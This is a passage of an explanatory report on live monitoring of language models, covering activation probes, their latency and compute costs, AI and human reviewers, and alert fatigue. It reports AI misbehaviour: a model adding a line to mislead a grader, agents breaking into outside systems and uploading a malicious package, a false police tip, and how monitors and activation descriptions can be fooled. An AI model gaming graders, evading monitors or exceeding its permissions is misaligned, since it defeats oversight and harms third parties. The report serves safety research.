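| Check | Time until the user has the whole answer |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0 seconds |
| Probe at every token | 8.4 seconds |
| Second model at every token | 408 seconds |
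| Second model once, on the complete held answer | 9.0 seconds |
| Probe at every token, second model once after a flag | 8.4 seconds, with a one-second pause in the text |

In the last row, suppose the probe raises a flag at the 100th token. The system stops showing text, but the model writes almost 50 more tokens while the second model reads. If the second model clears the answer, the held tokens appear all at once and the user loses no time overall. If it doesn't, the system discards them. The probe can therefore run on every token, but the system has to hold back text while the second model reads.

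A probe can realistically run in one millisecond. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe was a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters. That is large for a probe, but it ran in under a millisecond, while typical generation took 50 to 500 milliseconds. The paper also cites measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for separate guard models that read text. The fastest of these would finish within the time allowed for a single token, and the slowest would take as long as generating 71 tokens.

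Khatri and colleagues express the difference in two formulas. With separate guard models, the delays add up:

$$L_{\text{guard}} = T_{\text{prompt}} + T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{response}} + 2\,T_{\text{network}},$$

where the first and third terms are the times for checking the prompt and the response, and the last covers sending each of them to another computer. With a probe they give

$$L_{\text{probe}} = \max(T_{\text{model}},\ T_{\text{probe}}),$$

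which makes a fast probe effectively free. This formula fits an asynchronous probe. An inline probe has to finish before the next token, so its time adds to the model's, as in the formula for Undercurrent.

### What monitoring costs a busy server

A probe needs negligible computation compared with the model it monitors. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes could match the performance of a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model, while adding virtually no computation. The Iris Cyber Probe needs about 690,000 operations per token. Beam, the model it monitors, uses about 23 billion parameters and roughly 46 billion operations per token, so the probe adds less than 0.002%.

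The measured slowdown was much larger than that. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam in SGLang on four GPUs with up to 64 concurrent users, and released each token only after its score had arrived. The probe ran either on one of those four GPUs or on a fifth. At 64 users, the results were:

| Setup | Loss of throughput | Median time to complete a response |
|---|---|---|
| No probe | none | 3.16 seconds |
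| Probe on one of the four GPUs | 4.8% | 3.72 seconds |
| Probe on an additional GPU | 0.6% | 3.50 seconds |

Adding a fifth GPU nearly eliminates the loss of throughput, but output per GPU, counting all five, falls by about 20%, compared with only 4.8% when the probe shares a GPU. Even with the fifth GPU, the typical user waits about 11% longer for a complete response, because the tokens are ready before their scores are. When the probe shared a GPU, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

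An operator with spare capacity might prefer to share GPUs, and one whose GPUs are already full might prefer to buy another. Either way, scoring every token adds modest overhead. These measurements come from two 20-minute runs of each setup with one model, and the overhead could be higher on a server with slower connections between its chips.

### Going back

Regenerating from an earlier point takes more work than stopping. If the monitor raises a flag at the 90th token of an answer and the system returns to the 60th, it throws away 30 tokens that took 0.6 seconds to write, and the model needs another 0.6 seconds to replace them. The system also has to delete the discarded tokens' entries from the key-value cache. In LLaMA 2-7B, each token's entries are a key and a value of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers, or about half a megabyte, so the entries for 30 tokens take up about 15 megabytes.

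Deleting those entries is easy. Many engines already do something similar many times a second when a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model rejects drafted tokens, the engine discards their cache entries.

It can be harder to keep the 60 good tokens. Undercurrent can only end a request, so a system built on it would have to submit the prompt and the 60 tokens as a new request. The model would then process all of that text again, unless the engine had saved the cache entries for reuse. The model computes no new activations for tokens it finds in the cache, so a probe with a memory also needs a saved copy of its own state from the same point. The Iris Cyber Probe's benchmark used a cache of this kind and allowed up to 64 gigabytes for the probe's states.

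The flag's position does not reliably show how far back to go. At its main threshold, the Iris Cyber Probe's first flag came after the first harmful chunk in 795 of 2,828 harmful conversations. Going back to just before the flag in those conversations would have left the earlier harmful content in both the text and the cache.

By then, the system may be unable to take back some of the output. A chat service can delete a sentence from the screen, but the user may have read or copied it, and a program that receives the text through an API may already have acted on it. If an agent's command has already run, going back can make matters worse, because the model continues from a record that omits the command. It might, for example, send the same invoice twice. To go back safely, the system has to restore the files along with the text, or tell the model what it has already done.

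A flag that comes before the answer avoids these problems. Alfano and colleagues replayed 1,282 successful attacks on Beam, and their probe flagged 1,195 of them. In 1,171 of those cases, the flag came before the answer began, so there was no answer to withdraw. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, and an attacker who could adapt to the probe might delay the flag.

### Who has access to the activations?

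Only the party hosting the model's weights can run code inside the serving engine. A company that runs an open model such as Kimi K3 on its own or rented GPUs can install a probe there. A customer who uses a closed model through an API receives text but can't read the activations. Khatri and colleagues describe separate guard models as the best option with that kind of access. The customer can still hold back the text while another model reads it, and can hold back an agent's commands if they run on the customer's own computers.

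Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all use probes on their closed models but don't show customers the signals. The security company Mitiga asked AI developers to provide a live feed of their models' internal states, and its *J-Space, Ten Weeks On* reported in September 2026 that no such feed existed. Mitiga sells monitoring products and would benefit from one.

Outside experts can sometimes get closer access by arrangement with the host. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which Goodfire and three other organisations evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on its premises. Such evaluations may help show whether the host's monitors work, but they don't give a customer a warning about a particular request.

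A host could pass on a probe's verdicts without revealing any activations. Undercurrent includes a sample server that returns the verdicts with each answer. A customer could then hold a command whenever the host's probe flagged it, but would have to rely on the host's choice of probe and threshold. An attacker who is also a customer could use the verdicts to search for requests that the probe misses.

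## What can an AI reviewer add to the warning?

An operator who sees a score of 2.0 from the cheating probe knows only that it is above the threshold of 1.5. A language model could look into the case and decide what to do about it. Suppose the score jumps while a coding agent is fixing the date-handling bug. The system holds the agent's next command and sends the reviewer this evidence:

| Evidence | Example | Weakness |
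|---|---|---|
| The feature's description | "Gaming a test or a measurement" | It may be wrong or too broad |
| The score over time | About 0.2 for 300 tokens, then 2.0 when the agent opened the test file | It shows when something changed, but not why |
| Text that usually activates the feature | A passage about computers built to be fast only during speed tests | Other kinds of text may activate it too |
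| The conversation so far | The user asked for a fix that leaves the tests unchanged | The agent may not have written down its reasons |

If the command only reads the test file, the reviewer can release it. If the command changes a test's expected result, the reviewer can have the agent regenerate from before the jump, or steer against the cheating direction while the agent tries again. If the agent is deleting tests and hiding it, the reviewer can stop the session. When the evidence conflicts, the reviewer can keep holding the command and call a person.

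The reviewer's evidence has to outweigh the many false flags. Among flagged cases, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid E)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{harmful})}{P(E \mid \text{harmless})},$$

where $E$ is what the reviewer finds. For the monitor with a precision of 0.9%, the first ratio on the right is about 1 to 111. If the reviewer finds something that is ten times as likely in a harmful case as in a harmless one, the chance of harm rises to only about 8%. To reach 50%, the evidence has to be 111 times as likely.

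Every flag on a feature comes with the same description, so the reviewer can use it only to know what to look for. To separate true flags from false ones, the reviewer needs evidence specific to the case, such as the conversation, how the score changed, or a description of this particular activation.

### September 11th in an arithmetic question

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gave an early demonstration of AI-assisted review in October 2024. Its Monitor interface lets a user question Llama-3.1-8B and see which neurons are most active. To describe a neuron, software collects the text that activates it most strongly, a language model summarizes the pattern in that text, and another model tests the summary by using it to predict the neuron's activity on new text.

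When a user asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, Llama chose 9.11. Monitor's "AI linter", which groups active neurons by their descriptions and points out odd ones, flagged neurons about September 11th. Llama may have been treating the numbers as dates, in which case 9/11 comes after 9/8. The user could suppress the neurons and ask again. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Monitor study found that date-related neurons contribute to such errors and that suppressing them corrects the answer.

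A reader described a similar fix in a comment on Transluce's launch letter. Llama had counted zero r's in "berry" while neurons for currency and Indian cities were active, perhaps because "Rs" is short for rupees. With those neurons suppressed, it gave the right answer, two. This is one anecdote, and disturbing a model's neurons can change a wrong answer to a right one by luck.

Monitor is a tool for investigating models, not for guarding them in production. In both examples, a person already knew that the answer was wrong, chose which neurons to suppress, and could tell whether the next answer was better. A live reviewer has to decide without knowing the right answer. In its letter, Transluce does set a goal closer to monitoring, which is to let users search for cases where features related to deception are active inside a model but absent from its output.

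### How a natural language autoencoder works

Monitor's descriptions belong to neurons, so they stay the same from one conversation to the next. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the pair of models behind the earlier descriptions of Claude's activations, writes a new one for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to read:

1. They record an activation $h$ at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
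2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt with $h$ inserted where a word's vector would normally go. It writes a description $z$, usually a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the original activation.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser when $\hat h$ is close to $h$, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring them closer.

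The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

This measure doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. That alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the training in step 4 raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers began producing garbled text even as their scores improved.

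A verbaliser's normal-looking sentences might also contain a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered versions, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. On five tests with known answers, the descriptions also became more informative during training, though some gains were small. The score for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%.

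### What the descriptions revealed about Claude

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, Claude replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. But the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before that word, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

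In another case, a reviewer could easily have misjudged a description. The researchers asked Claude for a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions at the token where it gave the answer referred to deception, which a reviewer might take as grounds for stopping. But these references did not appear at earlier tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Claude was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A separate method of tracing features confirmed that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The best intervention would probably have been to keep the number and regenerate the sentence around it so the user learned about the conflict.

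A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, gave better grounds for concern. During training, it was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". According to the descriptions, this line was a way to mislead a grader. A reviewer could have caught the violation by comparing the script with the instruction, but the descriptions add a likely motive, which could justify a stronger response than a correction.

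Anthropic reports that on a test of destructive coding, the descriptions showed signs in 16% of cases that Claude silently suspected it was being tested, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers described 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. On the blackmail test, this method found less suspicion than Claude openly expressed in its text, because the 50 tokens usually missed the relevant sentence. Even descriptions of neighbouring tokens left the suspicion out. A reviewer therefore has to pick the right activation, and a probe's flag can help by identifying the token where its score jumped.

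In a more demanding test, an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. With NLAs and no access to the training data, the agent discovered the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. Even with NLAs, the agent failed in most attempts, although it could question the model repeatedly, which a live reviewer usually can't do.

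### Answering a reviewer's question

An NLA's verbaliser describes whatever helps rebuild the activation, which may not be what the reviewer wants to know. Huang and colleagues developed the Predictive Concept Decoder to answer questions. Its encoder compares each activation from Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps the 16 most active. Its decoder, a copy of Llama with a small trained add-on, receives only those concepts and a question such as "Is the assistant using any shortcuts to get the answer?"

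The researchers train both parts on web text cut into three consecutive passages of 16 tokens. The encoder reads Llama's activations on the middle passage, and the decoder has to predict the last passage. The encoder never receives the question that the decoder will later answer, so it has to keep concepts useful for many questions. The researchers then train the decoder to answer questions on what Llama assumes about its users.

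They tested it on three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. The decoder read activations from the prompt alone, so its answer could serve as a warning before the response. On jailbreaks disguised as a dream, the decoder identified the dangerous subject 50% of the time, while every other method, including asking Llama itself, stayed below 30%. On the most complicated jailbreak, the limit of 16 concepts greatly reduced the decoder's performance, which more than tripled without the encoder's compression.

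These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried three wordings of the question and kept the best one for each method and jailbreak. A live reviewer can't choose the wording after seeing the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted the scores of their own question-answering models by about ten percentage points. They also argue that a question can suggest its own answer. If a reviewer asks whether the model is being deceptive, a plausible "yes" is weaker evidence than a mention of deception in an unprompted description.

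A reviewer can check an answer against the list of concepts. When Llama refuses harmful requests, it usually cites the user's safety, but the decoder attributed about half of 50 refusals to legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts and responsibility. But the same description also covered full stops and references to future events, and a concept that broad might be active on many harmless requests.

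The arithmetic example is more convincing. On comparisons like 9.9 with 9.11, the decoder mentioned dates or times about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. This agrees with Monitor's finding, which came from suppressing neurons. A reviewer should trust a description more when an intervention has confirmed it.

### Fluent but false

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives a typical example of a false description. The original text advertised a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The description correctly mentioned promoting Korean studies at a university but placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. Claude's descriptions also tend to get the theme right and the details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they recurred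 at several neighbouring tokens, so it would help a reviewer to read a few descriptions and look for what they have in common.

Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make descriptions more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that invented content increased, and developed a training method that limits the increase. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Doing this throughout training made the verbaliser vague. For example, it described the Korean event only as an academic event "likely" at a university. Doing it briefly at the end of training made the claims more accurate with much less loss of detail.

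Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while explaining it wrongly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related point. Write $V$ for the verbaliser and $R$ for the reconstructor, and let $\sigma$ be any reversible rewriting of the descriptions, such as swapping "honest" and "deceptive" everywhere. If the reconstructor undoes the swap before it reads, then

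$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V.$$

The reconstruction is as good as before, but a reviewer who reads the words normally will believe the opposite of the truth. The tests with paraphrases and translations make such a swap unlikely in practice, but a high FVE can't rule it out.

Fixed feature descriptions can also be missing or wrong. Garg and colleagues had a language model name TRACE's concepts in three runs, reading 25 excerpts per concept each time, and kept a name if at least two runs agreed. Only 422 of the 796 concepts with enough examples, or 53%, received a consistent name. The named concepts covered 46.4% of the tokens in the test set, so a reviewer would have no dependable name for more than half of what the model wrote. Even a consistent name may be wrong, because runs of the same model can repeat the same mistake.

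Even a reviewer who has labeled a feature correctly may wrongly predict what steering it will do. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small Qwen model that activated most strongly on disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the feature should have produced more of them, but the model instead began to write like a contemplative philosopher, and at the highest strength the disclaimers disappeared. The researchers could also suppress any one of three features without harming unrelated tasks, but suppressing all three together turned recipes into placeholder text. A reviewer should therefore test an edit before relying on it, though a live system may not leave enough time to do so.

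### Do descriptions tell a reviewer more than the text?

Denamganaï tested directly whether descriptions help a reviewer to tell true statements from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote one true statement and eight false variants that changed a detail or two. A judge model then tried to pick out the true statement, using either the NLA's description or the transcript. The score is

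$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

where $A$ is the share of false variants that the judge ranks below the true statement, and $A_0$ is the same share when the judge receives evidence from the wrong conversation. If $A_0$ is 0.60, a gain of 12% means that $A$ rises to about 0.65.

The judge gained 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B with the descriptions, compared with 92 to 100% with the transcript. The descriptions were good enough to identify which conversation they came from, but they lost most of the detail. A reviewer should read the conversation itself for facts about it.

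Descriptions would be more valuable for facts that can't be determined from the text, such as why a model gave an answer. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then removed the hint to see whether the answer changed. A linear probe on the activation could detect whether the hint had caused the answer. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could recover little about whether it had caused the answer. This is a serious problem if the reviewer can overrule a probe, because the probe may have flagged something real that the description leaves out, and the reviewer would then release the output.

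Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result on Qwen3-8B. Longer training and access to more layers did not make its descriptions better at revealing whether a hint had misled the model. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about this. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against that explanation, at least for the models and questions in that study.

Other results are more favourable to descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the original text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with the descriptions, so a strong reviewer may gain little from descriptions that help a weak one.

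Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it made up the missing record without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records". Such signs appeared only about 1% of the time for honest transcripts. A reviewer would have little reason to doubt a well-formatted but invented licence number, so detecting this kind of fabrication may be one of the best uses for descriptions.

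### When the reviewer is a copy of the model

The verbaliser and the Predictive Concept Decoder are both adapted copies of the model they describe, which helps them interpret its activations but could also give them the same weaknesses. Huang and colleagues found that Llama often couldn't recognise what it had done after a jailbreak, even when it read a transcript of the conversation. An unmodified copy of Llama would therefore be a poor reviewer for those attacks. The decoder did better on average, so different training and evidence can overcome part of the problem.

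A copy might also share the model's motives, so if the model would lie about its plans, a copy that reads its conversation might lie to protect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely for a verbaliser, because training rewards it for putting as much of the activation as possible into words. More speculatively, they worry that some information can't be put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to name the trigger even when a simpler method can detect it.

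Using a different model as the final reviewer should reduce shared errors, but both models still read the attacker's text, which may be designed to persuade any language model that the request is harmless.

### Which reviewers work live?

An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, which takes ten seconds at 50 tokens a second. The monitored model could write another 500 tokens in that time. Describing every token of a 400-token answer would take 200,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and Anthropic says large-scale monitoring with NLAs during training is also impractical.

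Describing averages of neighbouring activations can reduce computation. With windows of 256 tokens, a 400-token answer needs two descriptions instead of 400. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, averaging helped reveal invented records because signs of the invention ran throughout the passage, but it made a secret word harder to recover because that signal was concentrated at one token. A Predictive Concept Decoder should be faster than an NLA. Its encoder performs about 134 million multiplications per token, less than 2% of the number of weights in Llama, and its decoder would take 0.4 seconds to produce a 20-token answer at 50 tokens a second.

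*Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a system that does not use a language model as reviewer. Small programs read the model's activations during generation and report evidence of restricted behaviour. A policy set by the operator then releases the held text, replaces it with a refusal or ends the response.

| System | Who or what reviews the case | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two-stage classifier | A language model that reads the prompt and answer | Live, after a probe's flag |
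| *Language Model Security Modules* | The operator's policy, using evidence from activations | Live, before release |
| TRACE | Nobody: it edits activations automatically | Edits live, concept names added afterwards |
| Natural language autoencoders | Researchers or an auditing agent | Afterwards |
| Predictive Concept Decoders | Researchers, in experiments | Outside live service |
| Monitor | A person using the interface | During an investigation |

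None of these systems has a language model read descriptions of activations while the output is held. The best time to try it is probably just before an agent runs a command, when the system can describe a few activations around the flag and the extra ten seconds do little harm. Until descriptions become more reliable, the reviewer should look further if one is worrying, but shouldn't dismiss the flag on the basis of a harmless one.

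## What can a human reviewer do in the time available?

A person is too slow to intervene while a model is writing. At 50 tokens a second, the model writes 6,000 tokens during a two-minute review, or fifteen 400-token answers. Steering and stopping therefore have to be automatic, and a person can decide only about text or actions that the system has already held back.

In the earlier example of a million conversations, the monitor with a 1% false-positive rate raised about 10,000 flags, of which 90 were correct. At two minutes per flag, reviewing them all takes about 333 hours. If the million conversations arrive in one day, the operator needs 42 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Each person would review about 240 conversations and find about two harmful ones.

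Reviewing the 593 or so flags left by the two-stage system in the same example would take about 20 hours.

Even then, a held conversation may have to wait until a reviewer is free. If flags arrive at random and every review takes $s$ minutes, the average wait for a single reviewer who is busy a share $\rho$ of the time is

$$W = \frac{\rho\, s}{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With 593 flags spread over 24 hours and one reviewer always on duty, the reviewer is busy 82% of the time ($\rho = 0.82$), and a flag waits an average of 4.7 minutes before its two-minute review begins. At $\rho = 0.95$, the average wait would be 19 minutes. With the original 593 flags, a second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the wait to less than half a minute, but each reviewer would be idle more than half the time. An operator who wants quick decisions has to pay for that idle time, and for more of it if attacks come in bursts.

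### What to hold, and what to do if nobody answers

Few people will wait several minutes for the next sentence from a chatbot, so a service usually has to refuse first and let a person hear the appeal. An agent's command can wait much longer. One workable set of rules is:

| What the system holds | For how long | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a chat answer | A few seconds, for an AI reviewer | Refuse, and let the user appeal to a person |
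| A command the operator can undo | A few minutes | Take a snapshot, then run it |
| A payment, an email or another action that nobody can undo | Until a person decides | Keep holding it, and eventually cancel it |
| A whole agent run, after a severe flag | Until a person decides | Keep it paused, then end it |

The last two rows fail closed, because a missing reviewer should not count as consent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar rule in its "auto mode", in which a classifier checks commands in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it has no interface for asking the user, the software ends the process.

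OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set a rule that the people paged are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. OpenAI is also building software to end an evaluation when nobody responds.

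These two periods can add up to an hour, in which one agent could write 180,000 tokens. That delay is acceptable when an attack takes days to develop, but much too long to stop a single destructive command.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects when an agent tries to escape a test environment, then automatically blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The person doesn't have to respond quickly, because the agent has already stopped.

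### What the reviewer sees, and who may release

A typical adult reads about 240 words a minute, so a reviewer with two minutes can read fewer than 500 words, with no time left to think. Some agent sessions run to over a million tokens, so the system has to select which evidence to show. To review an agent's action, the reviewer needs the held command, what it would change, what the user asked for, and the few lines around the point where the monitor's score jumped.

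A reviewer should read the agent's own explanation last, if at all. Anthropic's auto mode classifier never receives the agent's messages, so that the agent's arguments can't lead it to approve an action. When Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests, it tried out new monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards. They would have missed the case in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A hurried reviewer might well accept it too.

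Who should be allowed to release the output depends on the kind of flag. If a probe flags a request for help with a weapon, the user can't be the reviewer, because the user may be the attacker. If an agent is about to delete the user's own files, the user is often the best judge. In most of the cases that Anthropic's classifier missed, it had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project's code) doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. The user can confirm in seconds whether they approved the action, while the operator's staff would have to guess. When an action affects someone else or their property, such as a stranger's server, the user's consent isn't enough, and the decision should go to staff with the authority to refuse.

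### Recording decisions and learning from them

For each flag, the system should record the score, the evidence shown, the decision, who made it, why, and how long it took. A missing record can hide a problem for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations. About 50,000 contractors had this unfiltered access between May 2025 and April 2026. Reviewers were not sent the flagged conversations, so finding them later meant going back to the raw transcripts.

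Logs are also of little use unless someone is assigned to read them. In a letter to Anthropic about its incidents, US Representative Casar's office asked whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them".

Reviewers' decisions can help the operator set better thresholds. Suppose reviewers confirm 2 of 200 flags with scores between 1.5 and 2.0 (1% precision) and 40 of 60 with scores above 3.0 (67%). The operator could then leave the lower band to an AI reviewer and have people review the upper one.

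This works only if reviewers make the right decisions. If they dismiss a real problem, the operator counts the flag as false and may raise the threshold, so that similar cases no longer reach a reviewer. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some flagged training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for too long. By spring 2026, problems were also appearing faster than people could judge and fix them. The company froze changes to the training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them, and has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

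Reviewers' decisions also can't show what the monitor misses, because nobody reviews conversations without a flag. Checking a random sample of those conversations hardly helps when harm is rare. In the two-stage example, 7 harmful conversations remain among more than 999,000 without a flag, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.007 of them on average. Planting known harmful conversations is more practical, and it tests the monitor and the reviewers together.

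### Staff reading private conversations

When a false flag reaches a reviewer, a stranger may read a harmless user's conversation. In the example, a second automatic check cut the false flags from about 10,000 to about 500, so it protects privacy as well as saving time.

An operator can reduce the intrusion further by showing only the passage around the flag, hiding names and account details until a reviewer needs them, and recording who opened each case. It can also delete the text of dismissed cases quickly and keep only the score and the decision. Deleting the text makes it harder to check the reviewers' decisions later, so the operator may want to keep a small sample of full cases for longer.

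Companies' privacy rules for research don't transfer easily to safety review. When Anthropic piloted research on user data with Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR, its legal and privacy teams reviewed the plans, and it excluded data from business customers. The Claude Code conversations, about 250,000 in total, came from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. Reviewing flagged conversations can't depend on such consent, because someone planning an attack would decline. Instead, the operator needs to tell users in advance that staff may read flagged conversations, and let staff read only those.

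### How late do people find out?

When Anthropic investigated its cybersecurity incidents, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this search picked out. At two minutes per transcript, one person would have needed about 307,000 hours, or some 150 years of full-time work, to review just those 9.2 million. Goodfire cites the 481 million transcripts in arguing that human review at this scale is "completely infeasible".

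The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. One of the four dated from January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had left out the set that contained it, so reviewing those transcripts faster would not have helped find it.

These runs did allow time for a person to step in. Each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an early flag could have reached someone long before the end.

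A single action leaves no time for human review. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, claiming to remember someone matching a description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

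Claude's false tip did little damage because it was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Claude's instructions had forbidden it to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but not to submit forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action it found, all with minimal effects in the cases identified so far. If the system had held every form until a person approved it, a reviewer would probably have needed only a few seconds to reject this one.

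OpenAI says that if its current monitor of written reasoning had been running in July 2026, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been ample time for a person to act. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the attack in detail, and the page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the agents.

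On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious scanning of its research network. They traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, which were using a software storage service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff had a warning, an explanation and plenty of time, but they wrongly advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI's new rule would probably have helped, because it makes pausing the default unless staff can show that the flag is false.

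### How carefully do people review?

Claude Code traditionally asked users for permission before it ran a command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and about 48% of active users of the command-line version have set rules that let the agent run nearly any command.

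Anthropic tested reviewers more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures allow a full comparison:

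| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Under these conditions, having a person check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Repetition seems to have made the testers less careful. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Hospitals and security teams call this alert fatigue.

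The testers may have been less careful than ordinary developers because their own files were not at risk. Anthropic also published the results to support making auto mode the default. It did find a difference in the same direction among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

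People seem to pay more attention to some decisions than to others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. They often do so for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another approach, but they don't approve everything an agent proposes. Users have reason to care about a plan, and plans come up much less often than permission requests.

People who review flags are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. Anthropic's trial doesn't measure this because the testers received no recommendation. If an AI reviewer has already marked a case "probably harmless", a person with 200 more to read has a strong incentive to agree. One precaution is to have people record their own decision before they see the AI reviewer's.

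### What European law requires
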